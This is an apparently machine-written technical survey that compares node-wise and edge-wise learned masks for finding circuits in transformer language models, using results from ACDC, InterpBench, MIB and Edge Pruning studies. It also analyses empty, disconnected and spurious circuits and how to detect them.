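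The edges in the reference circuits are also uncertain. Conmy and colleagues turned the IOI circuit into a list of edges by joining every head in one functional group to every head in the group it feeds, then adding all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. The resulting reference probably contains many edges that the model does not need, which makes the edges implied by a node mask look less wrong than they are. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their references probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

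Two further tests used the compiled Tracr programs that Edge Pruning recovered perfectly, whose circuits are known exactly. The program for the fraction of x's has a circuit of 10 edges, and the list-reversal program has one of 15. Under zero ablation, node-wise SP had a perfect node-level AUC on both, but its edge-level AUC was only 0.829 and 0.801. ACDC had an AUC of 1 on both programs at both levels. These results are the clearest evidence that a node mask cannot specify individual connections, since node-wise SP ranked the nodes perfectly and still got some of the connections wrong.

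With corrupted activations, however, SP and ACDC both had an edge-level AUC of about 0.2 on list reversal. Zero ablation worked best on compiled models and worst on trained ones, presumably because most activations in a compiled model are already zero.

### Models trained around a known circuit

Hand-found circuits come from more realistic models than compiled ones, but they aren't known to be correct, as compiled circuits are. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tested the hand-found IOI circuit by replacing the output of each node in GPT-2 small with its output on another prompt and counting how often the model's answer changed. Replacing some nodes outside the circuit changed the answer more often than replacing some inside it. Replacing the first MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not studied, changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

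Gupta and colleagues' benchmark instead uses small transformers trained by gradient descent to contain a known circuit. For each one, they start with a compiled model and assign each node of its circuit to a node in the same layer of a new, larger transformer. The new transformer has up to four heads per layer, so that some heads can stay outside the circuit. They then train it on a combination of three losses.

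1. Replace a circuit node's output with its output on a different input, in both models. The new model should give the same answer as the compiled one.
2. Do the same to a node outside the circuit, in the new model only. The answer should not change.
3. Run the new model normally. The answer should be correct.

Gupta and colleagues added the second loss to an older method called interchange intervention training. Without this loss, nodes outside the intended circuit can learn to contribute to the answer. They trained each model until it passed both intervention tests on every validation example. They evaluated circuit-finding methods on 16 such models, whose tasks included removing repeated tokens and flagging spam keywords.

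The circuits in these models are better established than any found by hand, but when Gupta and colleagues replaced all the nodes outside the circuit with their means at once, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. They point out that changing so many activations at once can disrupt any model. Backup nodes are another possible cause of the lower accuracy, because training had changed only one outside node at a time. When training 69 models added later, they changed about half of the outside nodes together to discourage backups. The training acts on nodes and constrains edges only through their effect on the answer, so the node labels are more reliable than the edge labels.

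The study compared ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, node-wise SP and edge-wise SP by their edge-level AUC. The effect size in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen AUC from the first method is higher than a randomly chosen one from the second, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC over node-wise SP | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| ACDC over edge-wise SP | 0.028 | 0.541 |
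| ACDC over EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |
| Edge-wise SP over node-wise SP | 0.016 | 0.645 |
| EAP-IG over edge-wise SP | 0.308 | 0.514 |
| EAP-IG over node-wise SP | 0.001 | 0.684 |

Plain EAP did much worse than all the others. ACDC's lead over node-wise SP is large, and much clearer than on the hand-found circuits. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that ACDC is substantially better than edge-wise SP, but the effect size of 0.541 is below the threshold for even a small effect on the scale they use. Edge-wise SP and EAP-IG are statistically indistinguishable.

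In the paper's appendix, an AUC from edge-wise SP is higher than one from node-wise SP about 64% of the time, a medium effect. This is the most direct evidence that edge masks recover circuits better, since both methods learned their masks by gradient descent on the same models. But the scores cover only edges, so part of the advantage must come from the edges that the node masks imply. The appendix does not report whether edge-wise SP also finds the right nodes more often.

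The p-values also need some caution. Gupta and colleagues name an unpaired test, but the numbers look like those of a paired one. Their smallest p-value, 0.000031, equals $2/2^{16}$, the lowest value a signed-rank test on 16 pairs can give. For an effect size of 0.541, an unpaired test with 16 scores per method would give a p-value of roughly 0.7 rather than the reported 0.028. If the test was paired, ACDC's lead over edge-wise SP is tiny but fairly consistent from model to model. The study also tested ten pairs of methods, so a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.005. ACDC's lead over node-wise SP meets that threshold, but the difference between edge-wise and node-wise SP does not.

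Gupta and colleagues suggest that SP and EAP trail ACDC, which needs no gradients, because the gradients in these models are very small, possibly from training the models until they passed every intervention test. They noticed the small gradients when inspecting the models but did not test this explanation.

Small gradients alone should not cause the problem. If every gradient shrank by the same factor, the penalty would weigh relatively more, but a sweep over $\lambda$ includes smaller values that would compensate. The gradients would have to be misleadingly small in some places, for instance where the loss stays flat until a node is mostly removed. EAP-IG averages gradients over several points and might avoid such flat regions, which fits its good results. But SP also trains on many partly removed nodes, so it should avoid some of them as well. Checking whether SP does worst on the models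 with the smallest gradients could test the idea. Both kinds of mask depend on gradients, though, so this explanation doesn't account for the difference between them.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan (2026) used an extended version of the benchmark to train graph neural networks to predict circuits, with models whose circuits were known as examples. On 16 other models, the chosen network had a median edge-level AUC of 0.946, and an adapted method for explaining graph neural networks reached 0.950. These test models differ from those in the 2024 study, so the results do not show that either approach beats edge-wise SP.

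### Learned masks and attribution scores in MIB

*MIB* also reports results for nodes and edges, but it doesn't compare node masks with edge masks because its only learned mask, Li and Janson's UGS, is applied to edges. Its node-level results come from attribution patching.

The AUC column below is for a small IOI model with a known circuit, trained the same way as InterpBench's models. The other columns give the CMD, the distance from the full model's performance, so lower is better.

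| Method | AUC | CMD, GPT-2 on IOI | CMD, Qwen on IOI | CMD, Qwen on multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGS, a learned edge mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Edge attribution with integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Plain node attribution | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Random edge scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

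The learned edge mask does about as well as the best edge attribution scores on IOI but clearly worse on multiple choice, where even one of the node methods slightly outperformed it. The AUC column is hard to interpret because it comes from a single model. On that model, ablating each edge and measuring the exact effect gave an AUC of only 0.28, lower than random scores gave.

Node attribution usually scores much worse on CMD, which *MIB* attributes to the number of edges each node adds to a circuit. The benchmark counts all of a kept node's outgoing edges, even those that lead to removed nodes. Counted this way, the 34 heads and six MLPs in one of Haider and colleagues' IOI circuits would use about 27% of GPT-2 small's edges if each were kept whole. Counting only edges between kept nodes gives about 6%. The same node circuit can therefore look several times larger in one study than in another.

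Poor scores for node attribution also don't imply that a learned node mask would do badly. Conmy and colleagues had tested another node method, which ranks nodes by a gradient score almost identical to attribution patching. With corrupted activations and KL divergence, its node-level AUC was 0.668 on IOI and 0.642 on greater-than, while the learned node mask scored 0.842 and 0.827.

UGS, the learned mask, was limited more by memory use than by accuracy. Its memory use grows so quickly with model size that the researchers ran it on GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B but not on Gemma-2 2B or Llama-3.1 8B. They could run EAP-IG on all four models.

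### Node pruning against Edge Pruning

Haider and colleagues compared their node masks with Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning on GPT-2 small. They had no reference circuit, so they measured circuit size, KL divergence from the full model, and accuracy.

| Task | Mask | Edges kept | Heads kept (of 144) | MLPs kept (of 12) | KL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Node | 6.27% | 34 | 6 | 0.466 | 95.8% |
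| | Edge | 5.23% | 82 | 12 | 0.169 | 95.2% |
| Gendered pronouns | Node | 5.31% | 32 | 3 | 0.337 | 98.4% |
| | Edge | 1.12% | 40 | 12 | 0.070 | 98.8% |
| Greater-than | Node | 0.79% | 9 | 6 | 0.048 | 99.2% |
| | Edge | 1.25% | 36 | 12 | 0.044 | 97.0% |

The node masks removed more heads and MLPs on every task. The edge masks gave a much lower KL divergence on IOI and pronouns, and on pronouns they kept about a fifth as many edges. On greater-than, the KL divergences were almost equal and the node circuit had fewer edges, even though Haider and colleagues counted every possible edge between its nodes.

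Some of the difference in size comes from how the study counts nodes. It counts an MLP and all of its neurons as part of an edge circuit if any path, even a single edge, connects the MLP to the rest of the circuit, and Edge Pruning cannot remove single neurons. The head counts for Edge Pruning are also doubtful, because the paper's main results imply 36 heads for greater-than but its layer-by-layer list adds up to 74.

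The KL scores don't isolate the effect of masking nodes instead of edges. The node masks also removed thousands of neurons inside the nodes they kept, and they were trained with a loss that rewards a large logit difference between the right and wrong answers. On IOI, the node circuit's logit difference was 5.0, compared with 3.6 for the edge circuit, while Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 for the full model on similar prompts. The node circuit was probably overconfident, which KL divergence penalises. A fair test would train both kinds of mask with the same loss and leave individual neurons unmasked.

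The difference in time and memory is easier to interpret. Node pruning took 350 seconds and 6.3 GB of GPU memory, and Edge Pruning took 2,756 seconds and 33.4 GB. With 200 IOI prompts, the node masks trained for about 3,500 steps, slightly more than Edge Pruning's usual 3,000, so each step must have been much faster. Most of the saving comes from not storing a separate input for every node.

### One circuit with two scores

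A comparison can also go wrong after the search, because a circuit's score depends on whether the researcher ablates nodes or edges. Suppose node A feeds node B, and B raises the logit difference by 4. A also writes directly to the output, where it lowers the logit difference by 1, and a third node, C, raises it by 0.5. The full model's logit difference is therefore 3.5. The proposed circuit has two edges, from A to B and from B to the output.

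Ablating the nodes outside the circuit removes only C. A's direct effect remains, and the result is 3, or 86% of the full model's score. Ablating every edge outside the same circuit also removes A's direct effect, and the result is 4, or 114%.

The hand-found IOI circuit shows a similar effect. It scored 87% under node ablation and well over 100% in the edge-ablation test from *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. Specifying edges can also make a circuit match the full model less closely. When Conmy and colleagues kept all 464 edges between the eight heads of the docstring circuit, the KL divergence from the full model was 0.83. They then kept only the 37 edges that the circuit's discoverers had thought important, leaving out two heads that play no role on these prompts, and the KL divergence rose to 1.1. An ACDC circuit with 98 edges did better than both, at 0.67. Choosing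 edges can therefore improve on keeping all of them, but guessing the edges from a list of heads made this circuit worse.

The difference between node-wise and edge-wise masks matters when researchers convert circuits from different methods to a common format. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses edge masks to compare circuits from EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge-wise SP, which preserves the differences in their connections. For published circuits made of nodes, the paper keeps every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit. Keeping only the edges listed in the original publication could remove contributions that were present in the original tests.

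For a small model, the evidence favours edge masks for finding how the parts connect. Node masks need fewer computing resources to find which parts matter, and they can go down to single neurons. The table compares the two, with time, memory and KL divergence from Haider and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small.

| | Node-wise mask | Edge-wise mask |
|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Which heads, MLPs or neurons to keep, with every connection between them | Which connections between heads and MLPs to keep |
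| Mask values in GPT-2 small | 156 for heads and MLPs, about 55,000 with neurons | 32,491 |
| Time and memory | 6 minutes, 6.3 GB | 46 minutes, 33.4 GB |
| Compiled list-reversal program | Perfect node AUC, edge AUC of 0.801 | Perfect recovery |
| ACDC's lead on InterpBench (0.5 means none) | 0.742 | 0.541 |
| KL on IOI | 0.466 with 6.27% of edges | 0.169 with 5.23% of edges |
| KL on gendered pronouns | 0.337 with 5.31% of edges | 0.070 with 1.12% of edges |
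| KL on greater-than | 0.048 with 0.79% of edges | 0.044 with 1.25% of edges |

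## Empty and disconnected circuits

A mask-training run can also fail to produce a usable circuit. The run still returns a mask, a size and a KL divergence, so the failure is easy to overlook in a sweep over many penalties.

The mask can be empty, with no parts kept. It can keep some edges but no path from the input to the output, which makes the circuit disconnected. It can keep a path that carries only values that are the same for every prompt. It can also keep nearly everything. The output of these circuits depends on the ablation.

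| Result | Output with corrupted activations | Output with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | The model's output on the corrupted prompt | One fixed distribution for every prompt |
| Disconnected | Same as empty | A fixed distribution, possibly a different one |
| Path with constants only | Same as empty | A fixed distribution, possibly a different one |
| Nearly everything kept | Close to the full model's output | Close to the full model's output |

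The entries for corrupted activations follow from the formula for edge masks. If a node receives only corrupted inputs, it computes the same value as in the corrupted run, so $a_i=a'_i$. Keeping an outgoing edge of that node has no effect, because the mask mixes two identical values. Keeping an edge into a node also has no effect if no path of kept edges leads from that node to the output. In a disconnected circuit, at least one of these conditions holds for every kept edge.

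Zero ablation is different because most nodes add constant biases, so a node that receives only zeros can still output something. In GPT-2 small, even a circuit with no edges predicts a distribution over tokens, because the final normalisation step has a bias too. A disconnected circuit can shift this distribution and lower the KL divergence without using the prompt. If the model always gave the right pronoun with near certainty on the gendered-pronoun task, a circuit that always gave "he" and "she" half the probability each would have a KL divergence of only $\log 2\approx0.69$.

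An attention head can be on a path that carries only constants. Suppose that, under zero ablation, the mask keeps edges into a head's query and key but none into its value. The query and key still determine where the head attends, but the value vector is the same bias at every position. A weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the head's output never changes, even though the graph has a path through it. With corrupted activations, the same edges could affect the output, because the corrupted values differ between positions.

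Disconnected circuits are mainly a problem for edge masks. With a node mask, every kept node reads from the embedding and writes to the output directly, so a single kept head forms a path. Conmy and colleagues include the input node by default in node-wise SP, so an empty node mask still passes the original embedding of the last token directly to the output. On IOI with corrupted activations, this makes no difference because the last token is "to" in both prompts.

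### When an empty circuit has the lowest loss

With corrupted activations, the KL divergence of an empty circuit is the divergence between the model's predictions on the original and corrupted prompts. Suppose this is 3 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and that the true circuit has 60 edges and a KL divergence close to zero. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per edge, the empty circuit has a loss of 3 and the true circuit has a loss of $60\lambda$. The empty circuit wins once

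$$\lambda>\frac{3}{60}=0.05.$$

In general, the empty circuit has a lower loss than a circuit $C$ with $n$ edges when $\lambda>(D_{\text{empty}}-D_C)/n$, where $D$ is the KL divergence from the full model. The threshold is lower for behaviours that need many edges and for corrupted prompts that change the model's predictions only slightly. If the loss divides the penalty by the total number of edges, as Cao and colleagues' objective does with its mask values, the threshold of 0.05 for GPT-2 small becomes $0.05\times32{,}491$, or about 1,600.

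The best circuit can also jump from full size to empty as $\lambda$ rises. Suppose the KL divergence is 0.2 for the 60-edge circuit, 2.9 for the best 30-edge circuit, and 3.0 for the empty one, because half of the mechanism is almost useless alone. Then no value of $\lambda$ makes the 30-edge circuit optimal. It beats the empty circuit only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.003, where the 60-edge circuit is better still. The 60-edge circuit stays best until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.047, and above that the empty circuit is best.

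When the penalty $\lambda$ is very high, an empty circuit minimises the total loss, so a sweep over $\lambda$ should eventually reach one. The method has failed if a run ends with an empty circuit even though a good circuit would have had a lower total loss.

### Why gradient descent can get stuck there

A small invented example shows how this can happen. It is an illustration, not a published result. Take a chain of three edges with mask values $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ between 0 and 1, and suppose that the strength of the signal at the end is their product. Let the loss be

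$$L=(1-m_1m_2m_3)^2+\lambda(m_1+m_2+m_3).$$

The first term is 0 when the chain is intact and 1 when any edge is missing. The derivative for the first edge is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_1}=\lambda-2\,m_2m_3\,(1-m_1m_2m_3),$$

and the other two have the same form. When all three values are zero, each derivative equals $\lambda$, so raising any one of them increases the loss. Raising all three together by a small amount $\varepsilon$ doesn't help either, since it adds $3\lambda\varepsilon$ to the penalty and reduces the first term by only about $2\varepsilon^3$. The empty circuit is therefore a local minimum for every positive $\lambda$, however small.

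If the mask values can only be 0 or 1, the intact chain has a loss of $3\lambda$ and the empty circuit has a loss of 1, so the chain is better whenever $\lambda$ is below $1/3$. Gradient descent from equal starting values follows a different rule. If all three values are $m$, they grow only when

$$2m^2(1-m^3)>\lambda.$$

The left side peaks at about 0.65, when $m$ is about 0.74. If the penalty $\lambda$ is above about 0.65, the chain collapses whenever all the mask values start equal. At $\lambda=0.1$, it collapses if they start equal and below about 0.22, even though the intact chain would have a loss of 0.3 and the empty circuit has a loss of 1. If they start equal but higher, they settle at about 0.98.

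Descent can also make the opposite error, keeping the chain when the empty circuit has the lower loss. This happens between $1/3$ and 0.65 if descent starts from a suitable point.

A chain of three edges runs through two nodes. If we put the mask on those nodes instead of the edges, the loss is $(1-n_1n_2)^2+\lambda(n_1+n_2)$, and the same calculations give the following values.

| | Three edge masks | Two node masks |
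|---|---|---|
| Empty circuit is a local minimum | For every positive $\lambda$ | For every positive $\lambda$ |
| Empty circuit has the lower loss, with 0/1 masks | Above $\lambda=1/3$ | Above $\lambda=1/2$ |
| Chain collapses from every equal start | Above about 0.65 | Above about 0.77 |
| Equal starts that collapse at $\lambda=0.1$ | Below about 0.22 | Below about 0.05 |

The node mask is safer because it multiplies fewer values together. With only one mask value, even a small increase from zero lowers the task loss, so the empty circuit is not a local minimum when $\lambda$ is below 2.

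Longer chains collapse at much smaller penalties. For ten edges that all start at 0.5, the gradient of the task loss on each edge has magnitude $2\times0.5^9\times(1-0.5^{10})$, or about 0.004. The chain collapses at any penalty above that, although the intact chain would have a lower loss than the empty circuit up to $\lambda=0.1$. The three-edge chain survives from the same start up to about 0.44.

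A chain whose edges start at unequal values can recover more easily from one weak edge than from two. At $\lambda=0.1$, starting values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05 lead back to an intact chain, because the two strong edges give the weak one a large gradient. With 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the gradient on every edge is smaller than the penalty, and all three fall to zero.

### The same trap in a transformer

An edge mask under corrupted activations has the same problem at zero in real networks, which are not single chains. The gradient from the task loss for an edge from node $i$ to node $j$ is $(a_i-a'_i)\cdot\partial L/\partial x_j$. If the mask is empty, every node except the embedding receives only corrupted input, so the first factor is zero for every edge that doesn't start at the embedding. The second factor is zero for every edge that doesn't end at the output, because changes to the input of any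 other node can't reach the output. Only the edge directly from the embedding to the output can have a nonzero gradient. On IOI, even this gradient is zero, since the last token is the same in both prompts. The empty circuit is therefore a local minimum on IOI for any positive penalty, at least for masks without random noise.

Node masks allow training to restore a removed head in a way that edge masks don't. If the input stays in the circuit, a head with a mask value of zero still reads the original embedding, and increasing its mask value sends the result directly to the output. The task loss can then bring the head back into the circuit if that direct effect is useful enough to outweigh the penalty. This doesn't help a head whose only role is to send a signal to another removed head, which is in a similar position to a node in the two-node chain.

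Random masks make the trap less severe but don't remove it. At $\theta=-3$, a hard concrete mask value is nonzero in about 20% of draws, so a path of three such edges is open in about 0.8% of them. At $\theta=0$, the same path is open in about 58%. The noise therefore helps most before the penalty has pushed $\theta$ down.

Learned masks can also remove every copy of a part that has substitutes. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with two heads and an MLP that computes an OR gate, whose output is 1 if at least one input is 1. With both heads sending 1, the gate computes

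$$1-\max(0,\,1-x-y)$$

from their outputs $x$ and $y$. Removing either head alone changes nothing. The gradient at $x=y=1$ is also zero for both, and a method that ranks parts by their gradient in the intact model kept neither head. SP kept one of the two, along with several nodes it did not need. ACDC kept one as well.

Rounding a deterministic mask could remove both heads, as it can with any interchangeable parts. If the loss is the squared error of the gate plus $\lambda$ times each of the mask values $x$ and $y$, training settles where $x+y=1-\lambda/2$. If the mask values start equal, both end just below 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 removes both heads. In Conmy and colleagues' experiment, the random draws may have broken the tie between the heads.

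### Reported cases

In the main SP comparisons, Conmy et al. and Gupta et al. both trained node masks at many penalties and summarised the sweeps as ROC curves. Neither paper describes a particular run that produced an empty circuit. SP's very low AUC on greater-than with zero ablation could mean that many of its circuits were nearly empty, but this can't be confirmed from the AUC alone. The very small gradients that Gupta et al. noticed in their models would make empty circuits more likely at a given $\lambda$.

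In an ACDC run on IOI with a threshold of 0.0575, Conmy and colleagues removed unconnected edges after the search by deleting every edge that did not lie on a directed path from the input. They note that this leaves the computation unchanged because the removed parts carry corrupted activations. They do not report how many edges they deleted. The final circuit had nine heads, all of them in the IOI circuit found by hand.

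ACDC can leave behind edges that do nothing because it works backwards from the output. It may keep an edge out of a head and only later test the edges into that head. Suppose ten edges enter the head and removing each one raises the KL divergence by 0.05. Each increase is below the threshold of 0.0575, so ACDC removes all ten, although together they raise the divergence by 0.5. The head then receives only corrupted input, and the edge out of it, which ACDC has already kept, no longer does anything. A learned mask avoids this ordering problem during training, but rounding the mask can still leave disconnected edges if one value on a path falls below the rounding threshold.

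Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) describe this risk for edge masks in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*. They trained a transformer with 2.4 million parameters on several interleaved time series. Each series consists of five-dimensional vectors, and a fixed orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) turns each vector into the next. Labels mark where one series stops and another starts or resumes. To predict the first vector after a label, the model has to use the label to recall the right series. For the second vector, it could instead work out which series has resumed by comparing the first vector with the earlier series.

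Replacing the label with that of another series in the prompt suggested that the model uses both methods. In the fully trained model, this made the first prediction much worse but barely affected later ones. Daniels and colleagues then used a modified form of Edge Pruning to find a separate circuit for each prediction. They replaced KL divergence with squared error because the model outputs vectors, and they set removed edges to zero.

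| Circuit | Edges | Error on first vector | Error on second vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| For the first vector | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| For the second vector | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The two circuits have no edges in common. To round each mask, Daniels and colleagues used a binary search for the smallest threshold that brought the share of removed edges close to a 98% target. They warn that this "does not force a viable path" through the model. The search uses only the number of edges, so it can break a path by removing the edge with the lowest mask value. If the edges along a path have values of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.8, any threshold above 0.45 breaks the path, even if hundreds of other edges remain.

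The paper does not report that either circuit was disconnected, and the errors suggest that both work. Under zero ablation, a disconnected circuit gives the same prediction for every prompt. The vectors have an expected squared length of 1, so always predicting zero would give an error of about 1, or 0.2 if the error is averaged over the five coordinates. The circuits' errors of 0.01 and 0.02 are far below either figure, so each circuit must contain at least one path that carries information about the prompt.

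Some of the 240 edges may still not lie on any complete path. The two circuits share no edges, but differences in edges that have no effect are not evidence that the mechanisms differ. Each circuit makes much larger errors on the other's prediction, which is better evidence of separate mechanisms. Both circuits come from prompts with a single arrangement of five series, without separate training and test sets. Daniels and colleagues recommend testing more arrangements.

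Constants can hide a real part of a circuit as well as produce a misleading path. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position embeddings in the corrupted prompts when they tested the compiled Tracr models. Otherwise, parts that depend only on a token's position gave the same output on the original and corrupted prompts, and ACDC recovered none of them. A learned mask would lose them too, because only the penalty would affect their mask values.

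Gupta and colleagues measured the opposite effect under zero ablation. Their training method still allows nodes outside the known circuit to add a constant. One of their models computes the share of opening brackets so far minus the share of closing ones. Replacing any one outside node's output with its output on another prompt left the answers essentially unchanged. For the median outside node, replacing the output with zero changed 75% of the answers by at least 0.05. Across their models, most outside nodes with large effects under zero ablation had small outputs that varied little. A mask trained with zero ablation would probably have to keep many such nodes.

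In the model that flags spam keywords, zero ablation had the reverse effect. Zeroing a node in the known circuit changed none of the answers, although replacing its output with the one from another prompt could change all of them. If a search scored only the model's answers, keeping that node would not improve the score, so the search could discard the true circuit at any positive penalty. KL divergence might still show a change in the probabilities.

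The clearest report of circuits that keep nearly everything comes from Bhaskar and colleagues, who struggled to reach high sparsity with edge masks alone. A circuit with too many edges can score almost perfectly on faithfulness, so a faithfulness score alone would not reveal the problem.

One possible cause is starting the mask values too close to 1. For the standard hard concrete distribution, the penalty's gradient with respect to $\theta$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the mask value is nonzero. That product is about 0.14 at $\theta=0$ but only 0.0014 at $\theta=5$, so the pressure to remove an edge is about 100 times weaker at $\theta=5$. Optimisers that rescale small gradients reduce the difference. High starting values therefore protect useful paths from collapse but can also keep useless edges in place longer.

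### Preventing and repairing these failures

The chain example suggests starting with high mask values and raising the penalty gradually. If the values start near 1 and $\lambda$ rises slowly from zero, the three-edge chain survives until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.65. If an edge has no effect on the task loss, its mask value starts to fall as soon as the penalty is positive. A wide range of penalties therefore removes the useless edges but keeps the chain. This may be why a delayed penalty improved Cao and colleagues' search.

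Warm starts from attribution scores can help if they give high values to all the edges of a path. They are risky if the average starting density is low and the ranking is wrong. If a path has three edges, each with a keep probability of 5%, all three are present in only about one draw in 8,000, so the task loss is unlikely to restore the path.

A target sparsity below 100% stops the mask from shrinking indefinitely, but the targets above 100% that Bhaskar and colleagues recommend do not. Choosing the rounding threshold to keep a fixed number of edges prevents an empty circuit, but as Daniels and colleagues warn, it does not guarantee a path from input to output.

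Bhaskar and colleagues' extra node masks address the opposite problem, keeping too much. The chain example suggests that these masks may also make a path easier to break, because multiplying edge values by node values adds factors that must all stay above zero. But many edges share the same node value, so a useful node can also receive gradients from several paths at once.

Two searches along the kept edges can check whether a circuit contains a complete path from the embedding to the output. One runs forwards from the embedding and the other runs backwards from the output, and each marks every node it reaches. A kept edge lies on a complete path if the forward search reached its source and the backward search reached its receiver. If no edge meets both conditions, the circuit is disconnected. Each search looks at an edge at most once, so the check takes very little time even for a graph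 with millions of edges.

The graph must include every route that information can take in the model. For example, Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing quotation marks works, but a search over only its nine counted edges could wrongly classify it as disconnected.

With corrupted activations, researchers can delete any edge that has no path from the input or no path to the output, and the output will not change. Conmy and colleagues did this for edges with no path from the input. With zero ablation, researchers can safely delete only edges with no path to the output. An edge with no path from the input may still carry a bias that later nodes need, so deleting it can change the circuit's predictions. Such edges should be counted separately from edges that carry information about the prompt.

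If rounding has broken every path, lowering the threshold far enough restores one. A path stays intact as long as the threshold is no higher than the smallest mask value along it, so the highest threshold that leaves any path intact is the largest of these minimum values. In the example with values of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.8, the threshold can be at most 0.45, unless another path has a larger minimum. The resulting circuit is connected but may not be faithful, since the behaviour may need several paths.

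Path checks cannot detect a path that carries only constants. When ablation uses corrupted activations, comparing the circuit's output with the model's output on the corrupted prompt detects such paths, as well as empty and disconnected circuits. If the two outputs match on every prompt, the circuit transmits nothing that distinguishes the original prompt from the corrupted one. The comparison needs one extra forward pass, which also gives the KL divergence of the empty circuit, a baseline for measuring how much of the behaviour other circuits recover.

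With zero ablation, the corresponding test is to run the circuit on prompts with different correct answers and check whether its predictions change. Neither test can recover a real part that is constant across the chosen pairs. Recovering such a part requires corrupted prompts that vary the information it uses, as Conmy and colleagues did with position.

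## Circuits that score well for the wrong reason

A circuit can be connected, transmit information about the prompt and match the full model's output, and still describe the model poorly. Mask training searches a very large number of subnetworks, and the best-scoring one may combine parts into a mechanism that the full model doesn't use.

### Masks on scrambled networks

Masks can create an ability that the network didn't already have. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) showed that choosing which weights to keep can be enough to make a network with random weights perform a task. Cao and colleagues' reset versions of BERT raised the same concern about probes.

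Conmy and colleagues ran this kind of control for circuits. Their task was induction, or continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, such as predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The model had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. To make the reset network, they permuted each layer's query, key and value matrices along the head dimension. (In models with MLPs, they also permuted the MLP biases.) Permuting the weights doesn't change their values, so the average size of the activations in each layer stays about the same. But a head decides where to attend by multiplying matching coordinates of queries and keys. If the two permutations differ, each query coordinate is multiplied by the wrong key coordinate.

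The target was still the original trained network's output, so a mask on the reset network could come close to it only by producing a behaviour that the reset network lacks.

All the methods reached a much lower KL divergence on the trained network than on the reset network, so their circuits in the trained network depended heavily on what the model had learned. But SP with zero ablation and the gradient-based ranking of nodes could also lower the divergence on the reset network, and SP with corrupted activations could do so to some extent. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

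The mask may have lowered the divergence on the reset network by removing noise rather than by building an induction mechanism. Scrambled heads add noise to the predictions, and removing the noisiest ones would help even if the remaining network only predicted common words. In a separate experiment, Conmy and colleagues optimised each task's own measure instead of KL divergence, and the reset networks' scores barely changed with the number of edges, which fits the noise explanation. A direct test would check whether the masked reset network continues repeated sequences better than an empty circuit does.

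Zero ablation probably gives the mask more ways to score well for the wrong reason, because the mask can combine constants in the nodes' outputs into a useful fixed prediction. Edge masks would allow even more ways, but this experiment used SP only with node masks. Using masks on both weights and edges, Wei and colleagues got high vowel scores even on random speech models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this concern to other kinds of interpretability research. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found brain regions in a dead salmon that predicted social emotions. The paper argues that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, and that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a learned mask, an obvious alternative is the circuit that the same training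 finds in a reset network.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies this type of control to a method that looks for readable features in single dimensions of a model. None of 175 features reached the threshold for discovery in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. These results are reassuring for that method, but the method involves no training, so it has much less freedom than a mask to create the features it is meant to find.

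### Circuits that outperform the model

Even in a trained network, optimising a mask can produce a new mechanism if the loss rewards outperforming the model. When Conmy and colleagues searched for IOI circuits by maximising the logit difference, some circuits scored above 15, which corresponds to odds of more than 3 million to 1 in favour of the right name. The full model's odds are about 61 to 1, and the published circuit scores slightly below the model. Circuits with many edges did not reach these extreme values, presumably because they still contained parts that reduce the logit difference.

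These parts include attention heads, such as the two negative name movers in the hand-found IOI circuit. They attend to a name and lower its logit, while ordinary name movers raise it. Removing a negative head increases the logit difference and makes the circuit smaller, so keeping one lowers the score in a search that maximises the logit difference, whatever the penalty on circuit size.

Matching the model's logit difference instead of maximising it can still select the wrong circuit. Conmy and colleagues found this objective unstable with ACDC. Removing a helpful head brings the circuit closer to the model when the circuit scores higher than the model, and removing a negative head does so when it scores lower. In one run of an early version, the logit difference moved between 1.5 and 5.0, so the outcome depended on the order in which ACDC visited the edges. A learned mask has no such order,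 but it can still match the total with the wrong components. If one head adds 1 to the logit difference and another subtracts 1, leaving out both gives the same total with two fewer heads, so the size penalty favours removing them.

KL divergence is better because it penalises any change in the predictions, but it penalises the loss of a negative head only lightly. The table gives the KL divergence from the model for several invented circuits on a prompt where the model's logit difference is 4.11, assuming that only the two names have any probability.

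| Circuit | Logit difference | KL from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks a negative head that subtracts 1 | 5.11 | 0.006 |
| Lacks a helpful head that adds 1 | 3.11 | 0.011 |
| Heavily over-optimised | 15 | 0.16 |
| No preference between the names | 0 | 0.61 |

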